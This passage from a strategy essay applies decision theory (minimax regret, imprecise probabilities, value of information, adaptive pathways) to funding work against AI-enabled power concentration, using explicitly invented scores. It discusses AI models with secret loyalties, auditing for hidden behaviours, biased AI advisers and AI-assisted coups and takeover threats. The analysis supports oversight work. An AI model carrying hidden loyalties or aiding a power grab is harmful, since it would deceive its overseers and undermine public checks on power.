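If *A* is 12, *p* has to be above one third, as before. If audits are only half as effective as the funder thought, *A* is 6 and *p* has to be above 60%. Audits therefore fail if power grabs are unlikely or if auditors miss most secret loyalties. The funder could look for a redesign that helps auditors find more of these loyalties, such as giving them access to training records. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that such methods can also repair the conversation among experts, decision-makers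 and the public. For example, colleagues who disagree about *p* can still agree on what would make audits fail.

### Using a range of probabilities

Planners often have partial knowledge. For example, a planner may be confident that the chance of a power grab is between 20% and 50%, but have no reason to prefer any number in that range. Imprecise probability represents this belief as the set of all probabilities that seem reasonable. Similarly, Dominitz and Manski point out that survey statisticians often have little credible basis for choosing one set of prior probabilities about the people who didn't answer.

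The planner calculates the expected value of each option across the range. As before, audits score 2.8, the tools 4.6 and AI for legislatures 3.8 at 20%, and 6.25, 4.0 and 4.25 at 50%. There are several ways to choose from here:

- Under the maximality rule, the planner rejects an option only if some other option is better at every point in the range. All three survive.
- A stricter rule, called E-admissibility, keeps only options that are the best at some point in the range. Audits and the tools survive. AI for legislatures doesn't, because it beats audits only below 30% and the tools only above about 43%.
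- A cautious planner could compare the lowest expected values, which are 2.8, 4.0 and 3.8, and choose the tools.
- A planner could also compare the largest regrets in expected value, which are 1.8, 2.25 and 2.0, and choose audits.

Maximin and minimax regret still lead to different choices, although the gaps are much smaller than before. A largest regret of 1.8 instead of 2.25 is a weak reason to prefer audits, especially when one person made up all the scores. The range is most useful when it rules out options. If the funder could narrow it to between 35% and 50%, audits would be the best option at every probability in the range, and the choice of rule wouldn't matter.

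### Cluelessness

So far the planner has known the scores. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for a harder problem, the inability to tell whether an action will do more good or harm once all its effects are counted. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, for example, helping a stranger across the road might change who is born centuries from now, but we have no more reason to expect this to make things worse than better, so we can reasonably treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. In the complex form, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

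Much of the work on power concentration looks like the complex form. Government oversight and coordination tools, for example, could each do both good and harm. Nobody can assume that the good and harmful effects cancel out, because they have separate causes and may differ in size.

Andreas Mogensen concluded in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that if people represent this uncertainty with a wide set of probabilities and use the maximality rule, they may have no obligation to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants the wishes of sick children. This is because the indirect effects are huge and could go either way. The same can happen in the worked example, where audits score 2 points higher than AI for legislatures at a 50% credence in a power grab. If the indirect effects of audits could be worth anything from −3 to +3, AI for legislatures might be better, and the rule permits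 both. With wider ranges, it would permit almost any choice, including not intervening.

One reply is that a rational person should act on their best guess, since they have to do something. This avoids paralysis, but the result is hard to trust if a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. Another reply is to set aside the effects that nobody can assess and decide on the rest. That seems reasonable for effects such as the birth of strangers in the distant future, but it is dangerous here because a planner could set aside the shift effect, which is among the most important things to know about oversight. A third reply is to accept that several options are permissible and choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easiest to reverse.

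Planners working on AI-driven power concentration may be less clueless than someone trying to predict all the effects of a malaria charity. Some of the worrying effects would appear within years, and planners can influence them. For example, changing whom government inspectors report to could limit the shift effect of oversight, and a planner can judge whether it would without predicting the next thousand years. Predicting how long a dictatorship would last, or what would follow it, is much closer to the problem philosophers describe as cluelessness about long-run effects.

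Cluelessness is also a problem for Hadshar's argument. An intervention that affects every route can help in more ways than a narrow one, but it can also do harm in more ways. An audit of a military model has fairly few likely side effects, whereas a tool that changes how millions of people find information or coordinate could have many more.

### Do these rules really avoid probabilities?

Critics object that people who use these rules still judge probabilities, but hide those judgements in their choice of scenarios. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including one can give it enormous influence, however unlikely it is.

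Suppose a colleague who dislikes audits adds a fourth scenario to the worked example, in which news of the audits panics a company head into seizing power early. Audits score −20 in this scenario and the other two interventions score zero. The largest regret for audits is now 20, so minimax regret favours AI for legislatures, however unlikely the panic is.

Ranges have the same weakness. With a range of 20% to 50%, audits have the smallest maximum regret. If the top of the range is 45%, AI for legislatures does, and if it is 40%, the tools do. Few people could explain why they chose 45% over 40% or 50%.

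Another rule is to choose the intervention with the lowest average regret across scenarios. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study that uses minimax regret to choose its policy, considers this rule as an alternative. Averaging over the three routes in the worked example is the same as giving each a one-in-three chance, so audits and the tools tie. If the planner splits power grabs into two columns with the same scores, one for company heads and one for heads of state, power grabs get half the weight and audits win. Maximin and minimax regret at least avoid this problem, because a duplicate column changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret.

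This objection came up in the comments on *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author agreed that it was justified and that planning for wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but pointed to research on how to select or discover relevant scenarios. The author still thought these methods were better than the usual way of making policy.

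That reply seems right but incomplete. Deciding that a scenario is plausible enough to plan for takes a judgement about probability, but a much rougher one than choosing between 12% and 15%. Robust decision making also makes the choice less arbitrary, because analysts start with a very large set of futures and use the failures to identify which ones deserve attention. They still have to choose the variables and their ranges, though, and they can't find failures in futures that nobody thought to include.

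The best protection is to ask how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. In the panic scenario, suppose *q* is the probability of panic and the credences are 50/25/25 if it doesn't happen. Audits are then worth 6.25(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, and AI for legislatures is worth 4.25(1 − *q*). Audits are worth more only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. The funder and the colleague can now argue openly about whether a panic is more or less likely than 9%, though that is still hard to judge.

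### Which rule for which kind of ignorance

The right rule depends on what the planner doesn't know.

| What the planner knows | What to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A range of probabilities, all of which favour the same option | Expected value | Whether the scores are as solid as the range |
| A range that favours different options at its two ends | E-admissibility to shorten the list, then the largest regret in expected value | Whether a slightly different range changes the choice |
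| The effect of each option in each scenario, but nothing useful about how likely the scenarios are | Minimax regret | Missing options and far-fetched scenarios |
| The same, but with one outcome so bad that avoiding it matters more than anything else | Maximin, applied to the total outcome | Whether any option makes a real difference in the worst case |
| A standard that the plan has to meet | Robust satisficing | Who set the standard, and why |
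| How actions lead to outcomes, but not which conditions will hold | Robust decision making | What the model leaves out |
| Not even whether an option would help or harm | None of these | Whether a trial or a different design could settle it |

Most choices about power concentration currently belong in the second or the last row. A planner can at least argue about a range for audits and tools, but it is unclear whether government oversight would help or harm, and a more sophisticated decision rule won't resolve that.

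It's also wise to choose the rule before calculating anything, because with three interventions and this many rules, someone who already has a favourite can almost always find a respectable one that supports it.

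## Deciding whether to research further or act now

A planner who can't tell which intervention is best can choose one now, or pay for research and choose later. Research takes money and time, so it is worth doing only if it might lead to a better choice. The value of information is how much better the planner expects a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it.

### What a study would be worth

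Take the invented scores from the worked example, which measure the reduction in risk per $10 million, and suppose the funder gives each route a one-third chance. The numbers in brackets are the scores against power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference:

- audits are worth (12 + 0 + 1)/3 = 4.33
- public sense-making tools are worth (3 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4.33
- AI for legislatures is worth (5 + 5 + 2)/3 = 4.0

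The best single option is therefore worth 4.33. If the funder could learn the true route first, it would choose audits if the route was power grabs, AI for legislatures if it was economic forces, and the tools if it was epistemic interference. Its choice would then be worth (12 + 5 + 6)/3 = 7.67 on average. The difference, 3.33, is the value of perfect information.

No real study would be that good. The value of imperfect information is the same difference, calculated for a study that may be wrong. Suppose researchers can report whether power grabs are the dominant route, with a 70% chance of being right whichever answer is true.

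1. They answer yes with probability 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.3, or 43%.
2. After a yes, the chance that power grabs dominate rises from 33% to 54%, and each of the other routes falls to 23%. The funder chooses audits, which are now worth 6.69.
3. They answer no 57% of the time. The chance of power grabs then falls to 18%, and each of the others rises to 41%. The funder chooses the tools, which are worth 4.65, while audits are worth only 2.53.
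4. The average result is 0.43 × 6.69 + 0.57 × 4.65, or 5.53 before rounding.

The study improves the expected result by 1.2, about a third of what perfect information would add.

Suppose returns are proportional, so that half the money does half the good. A funder that spends a share *c* of its budget on the study then gets (1 − *c*) × 5.53 from the rest. This equals 4.33, the value of picking audits or the tools without a study, when *c* is about 22%, or $2.2 million out of $10 million. The funder gains nothing from the study at that price, so it should try to pay much less.

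Even 22% is on the high side, because it assumes a starting credence of one third, exactly where audits and the tools are equally good and almost any evidence would favour one over the other. If the funder started with a 20% or 50% credence in a power grab, with the rest split equally, the same study would be worth less than 4% of the budget. At 60% it would be worth nothing, because a "no" would lower the credence only to 39%, and the funder would still choose audits.

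The study's accuracy matters as much. At 60% accuracy, the funder with equal credences should pay at most 12%, and at 50% the study would be no more informative than a coin toss. Nobody could check the 70% figure, because there are no past cases of AI-driven power concentration to test the researchers on.

### What delay does to the price

Interventions can lose value while the funder waits. A rule about whom military robots must obey is worth most before the ministry signs the contract, and the next contract may be years away. If the delay destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the money could have achieved, the most the study can be worth becomes:

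*c* = 1 − 4.33 / [5.53 × (1 − *d*)]

| Value lost to delay (invented) | Largest share of the budget worth spending on the study |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 8% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 22% or more | Nothing |

A fairly modest delay is enough to make a decent study not worth funding. But delay only reduces the value of the money held back for the study's results. If a funder spent half its budget immediately and held back the other half, the study could still be worth up to 11% of the whole budget, before subtracting any loss from delay.

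Other funders can use the findings too. If five funders with similar budgets and beliefs would all act on the study, it is worth up to five times as much to the group as to one of them alone, though each might prefer to let the others pay for it.

### Which questions to research

These calculations suggest a simple rule for choosing research questions: prefer those whose answer would change the choice and can arrive in time. As an estimate,

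value of a question = chance that the answer changes the choice × average gain when it does × chance that it arrives in time

For a funder that would otherwise choose audits, the 70% study changes the choice 57% of the time, and the gain when it does is 4.65 − 2.53 = 2.12. The study is therefore worth 0.57 × 2.12 ≈ 1.2, the same as before. If the funder had only an even chance of getting the answer before it had to spend the money, the study would be worth 0.6.

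*Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, an earlier list of research questions about advanced AI, similarly explains how progress on each question could affect what key decision-makers do. A planner can do the same by writing down the possible answers to a question and what they would fund after each. If they would make the same grant whatever the answer, they can leave the question for later, even if it is interesting.

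Hadshar has listed three gaps that she would like researchers to fill, and the rule treats them quite differently.

The relative importance of the routes comes first on her list, and it would affect the choice because many people work on interventions that help against only one route. With the invented scores, though, a funder would gain 3.0 of the possible 3.33 just from knowing for certain whether power grabs dominate. If they don't, finding out which of the other two routes does would add only the last 0.33, because the tools and AI for legislatures both do reasonably well against either.

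A study of the routes may not give an answer in time, because the dominant route may not be clear until power is already becoming concentrated. A trial of an intervention looks more practical. Suppose the funder thinks audits are equally likely to score 6 or 18 against power grabs, rather than certain to score 12. If a trial shows the score is 18, audits are worth 6.33. If it is 6, they are worth 2.33 and the funder chooses the tools at 4.33. The average is 5.33, compared with 4.33 without a trial, so a perfectly reliable trial is worth 1.0, nearly as much as the 70% study of the routes. No trial would be perfectly reliable, but researchers have already tested auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours and could run better tests fairly soon.

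The next gap Hadshar identifies is epistemic interference. She found surprisingly little analysis of how it could happen, how serious it would be or how anyone could stop it. In a half-hour note, she argues from history that control of information matters, but that doesn't settle how AI would change it. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, nobody is trying to confuse anyone, but people's understanding of events falls behind because companies have stronger commercial reasons to improve other kinds of AI than the kinds that would help. In the middle, powerful actors understand far more than everyone else because they have better models and data. At the other end, they deliberately mislead people.

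The answer would change what to fund. If understanding merely lags, building better tools makes sense. If access is unequal, a new public tool may do little unless journalists and courts can also use the best models. If companies deliberately bias their AI advisers, tools built on the same models could make the problem worse, and audits for bias become more valuable. Some of this research could be quick, such as testing whether AI assistants favour their makers. Research into whether a whole society is losing its ability to understand events would take much longer, and Hadshar suspects the point of no return may come early. A funder could reasonably pay for the quick tests and a few cheap prototypes at the same time.

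The last gap, why extreme power concentration would be bad, seems less pressing to Hadshar. She is convinced mostly by common sense and a dislike of the idea of one actor dominating the universe. Two arguments for accepting a dictator are that it might be the only way to prevent an AI takeover, and that any dictator would eventually think carefully about morality and do good. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that rulers certain to stay in power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, though they might still do it out of spite or fanaticism. But rulers who never questioned their own views could make their moral mistakes permanent, as if the Romans or the Victorians had been able to do so with theirs.

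This question can affect the choice too. If the main danger is that one person with peculiar values decides everything, power grabs become the most important route, because it is hard for a single person to end up in charge without one. In the invented example, a funder with a 25% credence in power grabs would choose the tools if all the outcomes were equally bad, and audits if dictatorship were twice as bad. But much of the disagreement is about values, and another year of research probably wouldn't resolve it. The funder can at least check whether the choice changes within the range of values its staff hold, and drop the question if it doesn't.

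### Early events or late ones

The same rule applies to interventions. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that there is some reason to focus on what will happen first, though she wasn't sure the order itself was the reason. It may be that a world that still resembles ours is easier to influence. People can model today's courts and companies, but plans for institutions that don't yet exist are mostly guesswork. Unlike later events, early ones also leave no time for AI systems to help with solutions.

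This is one reason she doesn't put power grabs first, since she expects many of them to come late, in a much-changed world. She has a similar doubt about economic forces, which could take a long time to take effect and are hard to influence now. She still wants some people to think ahead about how to run an economy that doesn't need human labour.

Other people are confident that power grabs matter most, and they have several good arguments. One is that people might notice a slow economic change and respond to it, while a competent plotter would hide a power grab until it was too late to respond. Another is that a world with many power grabs could have especially bad rulers, because, as Hadshar herself points out, power-seeking may go together with traits such as sadism and a lack of empathy.

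With a large intelligence explosion, a power grab could come late in AI's development and still be only a few years away. Hadshar accepts that existing institutions might then be too slow to react. She also thinks that anyone trying to build up power through control of information would have little time to do so in such a fast world, so epistemic factors would matter more if progress were slower. The danger from a head of state doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so it could arise while governments still look much as they do now.

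A planner needs to estimate when the chance to act will end, which can be long before the danger arrives. Suppose a president could use military AI for a coup in eight years, but the defence ministry will set a procurement rule next year on whose orders the AI must refuse. Work on that rule is urgent, while detailed plans for resisting a coup by systems that nobody can yet describe can probably wait. This supports much of Hadshar's argument about timing, but it doesn't make power grabs a low priority.

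### Leaving questions to later researchers

Forethought's *Which questions can't we punt* makes a related argument about research. There are more open questions about AI strategy than people to answer them, and AI should eventually make it possible to do vastly more of this work. Research done today on a question that matters only after that might therefore be worth a tiny fraction of what it seems. The essay proposes a "just-in-time" approach, in which researchers concentrate on the decisions that people must make before then.

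It defines this early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. Its rough guess is five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. For later problems, researchers should assume that a question can wait unless they find a specific reason it can't. They should still do some low-effort work on the questions they postpone, in case they have misjudged which can wait.

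On this view, work on coups that would require very advanced AI can mostly wait, though it may be worth building coalitions against them now and studying how early decisions could set precedents. Nearer-term coups, and power becoming concentrated without a coup, remain current priorities. So does identifying which existing checks and balances will fail as AI spreads, because it would be too late to start after they fail.

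In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that timing should affect priorities but thought it shouldn't decide them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none in time. This roughly halves the value of working on the question now. But the best project on one topic is often more than twice as valuable as the best on another, so the question may still be the better one to work on. If the chance of AI doing the work is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth, and a difference between topics is much less likely to make up for that.

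If research has logarithmic returns, the ideal amount of work on a question is proportional to the chance that people will still need to answer it. For example, twelve researchers might face two equally important questions, one early and one late. If there is a 50% chance that AI will answer the late question, eight should work on the early one and four on the late one. At 90%, the split is about eleven to one.

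Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% sure that AI help will arrive in time. Outsiders might not have access to the tools, people might need the analysis early so that its ideas have time to spread, or AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at conceptual work. One of the essay's authors replied that higher confidence can be reasonable. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon.

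That analogy is weak for power concentration, because the people who get the new capacity first may be the ones who need watching. If a company had AI strategists far better than anyone else's and kept them to itself, total research capacity might have grown a hundredfold while courts, journalists and rival companies had hardly gained any. Postponing research on how to restrain the company until then would leave the company to do that research itself. So defenders are least likely to get AI help in some of the cases where they would most need it. Wider access to good models makes it safer to postpone research, which is another reason to value such access.

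Thinking harder also does little to speed up some kinds of preparation, such as building coalitions (an example from a commenter on the essay), passing a law, or persuading an army to change its chain of command. Another commenter suggested doing some work even on questions that can wait, because people who know what good work looks like will be better at getting AI to do it.

Fast AI progress in 2026 strengthens one part of Forethought's argument and weakens another. The AI Futures Project reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over three to five months early in the year. If AI's ability to do strategic research is improving as quickly, AI may be able to help with this research sooner, and more questions can wait.

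But progress in coding is only indirect evidence about progress in strategy. In November 2026, James Tillman wrote in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter that some models now keep improving when they get far more computing power for a task than they used per task in training. He expects this to bring the most impressive capabilities sooner and to make it harder to rule out dangerous ones through testing. He also thinks it probably works better in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where small steps forward are easy to recognise. Good political strategy is much harder to recognise, at least until AI systems learn to judge it. AI that helps a plotter break into military systems could therefore arrive before AI that helps a legislature decide how to respond. In that case, more of the danger would fall within the early period, and fewer questions about power grabs could wait.

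Waiting for research also loses more value when the early period is shorter. Suppose the interventions in the invented example do all their good at a steady rate before the period ends. If the period lasts fifteen years, waiting a year for a study loses about 7% of their value, and the funder with equal credences could still spend up to 16% of its budget on the study. If the period lasts five years, the loss is 20% and the spending limit is 2%. If it lasts a year and a half, the funder shouldn't wait for the study at all. Fast progress is therefore a reason to prefer research that takes weeks or months, and to keep learning after making the first grants.

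### When research adds to the danger

Research on this subject can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In the invented example, the 70% study lowers the expected risk by an extra 0.012 percentage points, or about one chance in 8,000. If publishing the study raised the risk by the same amount, the study would have no net benefit even if it were free.

80,000 Hours warns that publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. It could also prompt those who stand to gain from concentrated power to organise against an intervention.

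Hadshar also warns of making the issue partisan. An angry article about greedy elites could ruin the chance of a very broad coalition if it led readers to see audits or transparency rules as a left-wing or right-wing cause. This harm is particularly hard to estimate, because no one could tell which article caused it.

The proposed precautions mostly concern what to study and how much to publish. 80,000 Hours suggests favouring work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, such as developing audits or transparency measures, over detailed accounts of how someone could take over. This fits the calculations above, in which a trial of audits was worth nearly as much as a study of the routes. Publishing a trial's full results could still reveal which loyalties the auditors failed to find, so researchers might publish the overall success rate and share the details only with auditors and developers.

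Hadshar recommends keeping public work fairly abstract and asking who would learn something new from it. Since she isn't technical, she thinks she is unlikely to notice a clever technical route that the head of an AI company has missed. She might more easily notice something that hasn't occurred to a head of state whose country has little AI, so she would be more careful about publishing that.

Both sources also recommend less adversarial language. Hadshar first wrote her 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject to extreme power concentration partly because she had come to care more about the other routes to it, and partly because she wanted a duller title that people would be less likely to fight over. "Boring is good," she told 80,000 Hours. She advises getting a lot of feedback on tone. In the profile, she writes that people who lack good judgement about these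 risks, and don't know anyone who has it, should probably work on something else. She also thinks the work is a poor fit for researchers who need to write freely.

These precautions also have drawbacks. If researchers leave out the details, other people can't check their reasoning, and in a field this small a mistake could go unnoticed for years. The legislators who would have to act may also overlook a paper with a dull title. One compromise is to show a full draft privately to a few people with different politics and technical backgrounds, and to decide how much to publish after hearing what each of them learned from it.

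## Dividing resources and revising the division

A funder can usually divide its money among several interventions and change the division as it learns more. But money moved away from the best option tends to do less good.

### When a split beats the best single option

Suppose the funder in the worked example has $10 million and gives power grabs a 50% chance and each of the other two routes 25%. With the invented scores, spending it all on audits has an expected value of 6.25, and spending it all on public sense-making tools has an expected value of 4.0. If the benefit is proportional to spending, any split between the two is worth less than 6.25, and an even split is worth 5.1. A funder who cares only about expected value should therefore put everything into audits.

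If returns diminish instead, so that the good done grows with the square root of the money and a quarter of the money does half the good, the best split is about 71% for audits and 29% for tools, which is worth 7.4. Returns depend on what the whole field spends, so a small donor to a large field barely affects them. But power concentration is a tiny field, and a funder with $10 million could easily run out of good proposals in one area.

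Splitting money can also help when options fail for different reasons and one success is enough. Say two teams try different ways of detecting secret loyalties, each with half the money and a 30% chance of success, and auditors everywhere could adopt whichever method worked. If the teams' chances are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 30%. The expected number of successes is 0.6 in both cases, so a funder who only counted expected successes would miss the difference. If one team would have a better than 51% chance with all the money, backing only that team would be the better choice.

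Some interventions depend on each other, such as AI for courts and law-following AI for ministries, so it is better if they tend to succeed together. If each has a 30% chance of success, both succeed 9% of the time if their outcomes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. A funder should probably try to get both adopted in the same country instead of each in a different one.

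A split can also limit regret, the shortfall from the best option in each scenario. With proportional returns and the same invented scores, putting 62% into audits and 38% into the tools gives these results:

| Invented scores | Power grab | Economic forces | Epistemic interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single option | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 62% audits, 38% tools | 8.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Regret of the split | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

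The split's largest regret is about 3.5, compared with 5 for audits, 7 for AI for legislatures and 9 for the tools. But with credences of 50/25/25, its expected value is 5.4, about 14% less than that of audits alone. Adding AI for legislatures lowers the largest regret only slightly, to 3.4 under the best three-way split (61% audits, 31% tools and 8% AI for legislatures).

### How two funders have divided their money

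Longview Philanthropy did not rank the twelve priority areas in its 2026 call. The table groups them by type of intervention, though some fit in more than one row. Law-following AI, for example, would bind developers but matter mostly inside governments.

| Kind | Areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | AI integrity and secret loyalties; policies of leading AI companies; law-following AI |
| Institutional | Oversight of AI in government; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance; political economy |
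| Epistemic | Monitoring the situation; AI tools for citizens |
| None of these | Foundational research; building computing capacity in democracies; field building |

No kind of intervention dominates Longview's list, as one would expect from a funder that doesn't know what works. Longview says its understanding will "likely prove incomplete and partly wrong" and that it wants a wide portfolio. But it seems less uncertain about the threat than about the remedies, since the list is less balanced across the routes to concentrated power. Six areas (the three governance ones, government oversight, weapons and surveillance) mainly concern people who deliberately use AI to gain or keep control, while only political economy is mainly about economic forces.

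A long list of areas also costs a funder little, because an area uses no money until someone submits a good proposal. The size and length of the grants are more informative. At $100,000 to $2 million a year, $10 million would pay for five to a hundred one-year grants. First grants are short, but projects that show some success may get larger renewals. Longview expects many grantees to change direction as they learn. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, although it suits a software prototype better than work on a law that takes three years to pass.

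The earlier programme, described in the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million and funded thirteen projects. If the institute spent all of it, the average grant was about $300,000. One of its initial aims was to find out who was working on the problem, and much of the money went to investigation. Of the nine projects it summarises, five mainly study or expose how power is becoming concentrated:

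- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and the military.
- CalMatters and The Markup, two news organisations, are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
- Formation Research is modelling how power structures could become permanent.
- Two other projects are building the index of AI-enabled power concentration and reviewing laws on mass surveillance.

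The other four are closer to interventions. They cover safeguards that users can't easily remove from openly available models, guidance on national security in antitrust cases, simulated tests of defences against AI manipulation, and a system that pays data owners each time an AI company queries their content.

The Future of Life Institute also put more weight than Longview on who owns AI and who benefits from it. Its suggested topics included publicly controlled AI, income redistribution and AI assistants loyal to their users. Longview put more weight on secret loyalties and the state's use of force. Neither choice is clearly wrong, and the field is better diversified than if both had issued the same call.

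Later grants have mostly gone to neighbouring problems. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* highlights eight awards, none of them mainly about extreme power concentration. The closest supports "Unmasking AI", which examines, among other things, the relationship between big technology companies and governments. (The institute made many of its other 2025 grants through separate calls.)

Humanity AI, a joint philanthropic fund, has announced more than $18 million in grants, some of it to twelve organisations working on subjects such as democratic institutions, workers' rights and journalism, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The Mellon Foundation's version of the announcement lists the AI Now Institute among those receiving $500,000. In November 2025, the Ford Foundation had also approved $367,500 for AI Now's research into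 the harms of concentrated power in the technology industry. This work could also help prevent extreme concentration, but a planner shouldn't count all of its funding as spending on that problem.

### What one researcher should do

A funder can pay whoever is best at each task, but a researcher has only their own skills to offer. With the invented scores and credences of 20/40/40, tools are worth 4.6 and audits 2.8. A machine learning researcher who would achieve twice as much as a typical person on audits, but only an average amount on tools, should still choose audits, because 2 × 2.8 is 5.6, which is more than 4.6. Differences in skill this large seem quite common, whereas the scores are little more than guesses, so personal fit will often determine which option a researcher should choose.

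Individuals also have less reason to diversify. Someone who spends half the week on audits and half on constitutional law may never get good at either. The field can hedge by having different people specialise in different things, which works as long as they don't all follow the same ranking.

80,000 Hours advises most people only to bear the risk in mind, but tells those who are well placed to work on it that doing so is "pretty likely to be your best option". Bearing the risk in mind matters for staff at AI companies or in AI policy, who might otherwise make decisions that concentrate power by accident. Few jobs focus directly on the problem. For people who want to start, 80,000 Hours suggests working on law-following AI, audits and protection against tampering, tools for reasoning and coordination, or policies that distribute power over AI. It describes the policy work as less well scoped,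 so that work probably suits someone who can define their own project.

The Forethought *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, indicates who is well placed to do this work. Forethought wanted expertise in fields such as national security, information security, AI auditing, democratic backsliding and antitrust. It also wanted people who would take very advanced AI seriously and could make progress in poorly scoped areas. Applicants didn't need a concrete idea. Anyone unsure of their fit could test it with little commitment before changing careers, and Longview's career funding, typically for about three months, was partly for this.

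### Making a plan that can change

Any division of resources will probably look wrong in a few years. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe how to plan for that from the start. Their method has ten steps, which come down to roughly these:

1. The planners define success in measurable terms and list the main uncertainties.
2. They estimate when each possible action would stop being good enough in each scenario, which they call its sell-by date.
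3. They link the actions into pathways, each showing what could follow when an action reaches its sell-by date, and choose a few that people with different values prefer.
4. They choose signposts to monitor, set a threshold for each and prepare the response.
5. They take the first steps, including any needed to keep later options open, and leave the rest until a signpost crosses its threshold.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. The largest increase they considered in the lake's spring level would secure the supply beyond 2100, but it would be expensive and bad for wildlife. They estimated that existing policy would be good enough for about 30 years. Their plan therefore starts with more flexible water levels and more efficient use of water, while planning rules prevent building on land that a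 higher lake would flood. According to newer model results, existing policy might last about 50 years, in which case an early start on the dikes needed for a higher lake would have been premature.

The case was a simplified illustration and relied heavily on expert judgement, so it is weak evidence that such plans work better than others. Work on power concentration also has no equivalent to the case's measurable target, which was a water shortage no more than once every ten years. Haasnoot and colleagues note that even water policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when an action has stopped working.

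Still, a funder can use the same structure. With invented figures, it might spend $6 million of its $10 million now, 62% on audits and 38% on tools, and keep $4 million for responses. The first steps could include training auditors and persuading ministries to include in their contracts a right to inspect AI systems later. Such a clause takes little effort to add now but would be very hard to add once a ministry depended on one supplier.

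The funder can prepare several kinds of response. If a company attacks the auditors' competence, the funder might pay for an independent check of their work without changing the plan. If auditors miss a secret loyalty that later comes to light, the funder could make access to training records a condition of further grants. The funder might use a scandal over a military contract to propose a procurement rule, much as Haasnoot and colleagues expect a dry year to increase support for changing the water system. If a government merged all the leading developers into one project, the funder would have to reconsider the whole plan.

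### Four signposts

The values in this table come from different sources and dates. The thresholds are invented, and a real planner would need to justify each one.

| Signpost | Latest value | Invented threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity that the three largest owners control | Over two-thirds | 80% | Fund access to the best models for outside auditors, and computing capacity elsewhere, before paying for more audits |
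| Forecast that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal AI weapon by 2030 | 30% | 45% | Spend the reserve on rules about whose orders such weapons must refuse |
| LEAP experts' forecast that two of the eight large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | About 25% | 35% in two surveys in a row | Stop funding measures that give the executive power over AI companies, and fund courts and legislatures instead |
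| Labour's share of US GDP | About 60% | 55% | Move money from audits to work on taxation and people's economic leverage |

The computing figure, from Stead and Hobbs, stands in for the gap between leading developers. A better measure would be how many months the second-best developer needs to catch up with the best, counting models that companies use only internally. The share of AI research done by AI could give an earlier warning, because a developer might pull ahead soon after automating its own research. CFG's threshold, AI agents that make the whole research process at least three times faster, would be a reasonable trigger. But to check either measure, outsiders would need access to the developers' records.

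The weapons forecast is from Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours cites it without a date. A forecast with a fixed deadline tends to fall as the deadline approaches, even if the danger stays the same. For example, a 30% chance over five years, at a constant yearly risk, would fall to 13% once two years were left. A funder waiting for the forecast to reach 45% might then relax even though the yearly risk had not changed. Asking forecasters each year about the following five years would be better.

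The response also needs time to work. If a ministry takes two years to adopt a rule specifying whose orders its weapons must refuse, a funder that waits for the first confirmed deployment will be at least two years late. The threshold is therefore a forecast of deployment. Haasnoot and colleagues make the same point about water projects, most of which have to be started before they are needed.

They also found that gradual changes, such as sea-level rise, are easier to detect than changes in extremes, such as peak river flows. Labour's share of GDP is a gradual signpost. It has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a fall to 55% would be hard to dismiss as noise. By then, though, many people might already have lost the leverage that the response is meant to protect.

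Some of the most important changes may not show up in published figures. Longview's monitoring area covers secret agreements between governments and AI developers, and how officials use AI in critical work. Paying investigators to look for these would be an intervention in itself and would also improve the signposts.

### How portfolios go wrong

A funder can divide its money too many ways. Splitting $10 million equally among Longview's twelve areas would give each about $830,000, enough for a small team but perhaps not for a serious trial. If a funder replaced the newsroom trial described earlier with three trials a third of its size, each would have about a 37% chance of detecting an effect on officials, instead of 80%. The researchers could recover much of the lost statistical power by using the same measures and pooling their results, but only if the funder asked them to before they started.

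Shared causes of failure are harder to spot. Suppose there is a 40% chance that something makes every project fail, such as the leading developers refusing access to their models, and that otherwise each project has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. Each project then has a 30% chance of success overall. Two projects have a 45% chance of at least one success, compared with 51% if they were fully independent, and ten have about a 60% chance, compared with 97%. Adding more projects like these can never raise the chance above 60%. The funder would do better to include a project that can work without the developers' help, such as a tool that uses public records and an openly available model.

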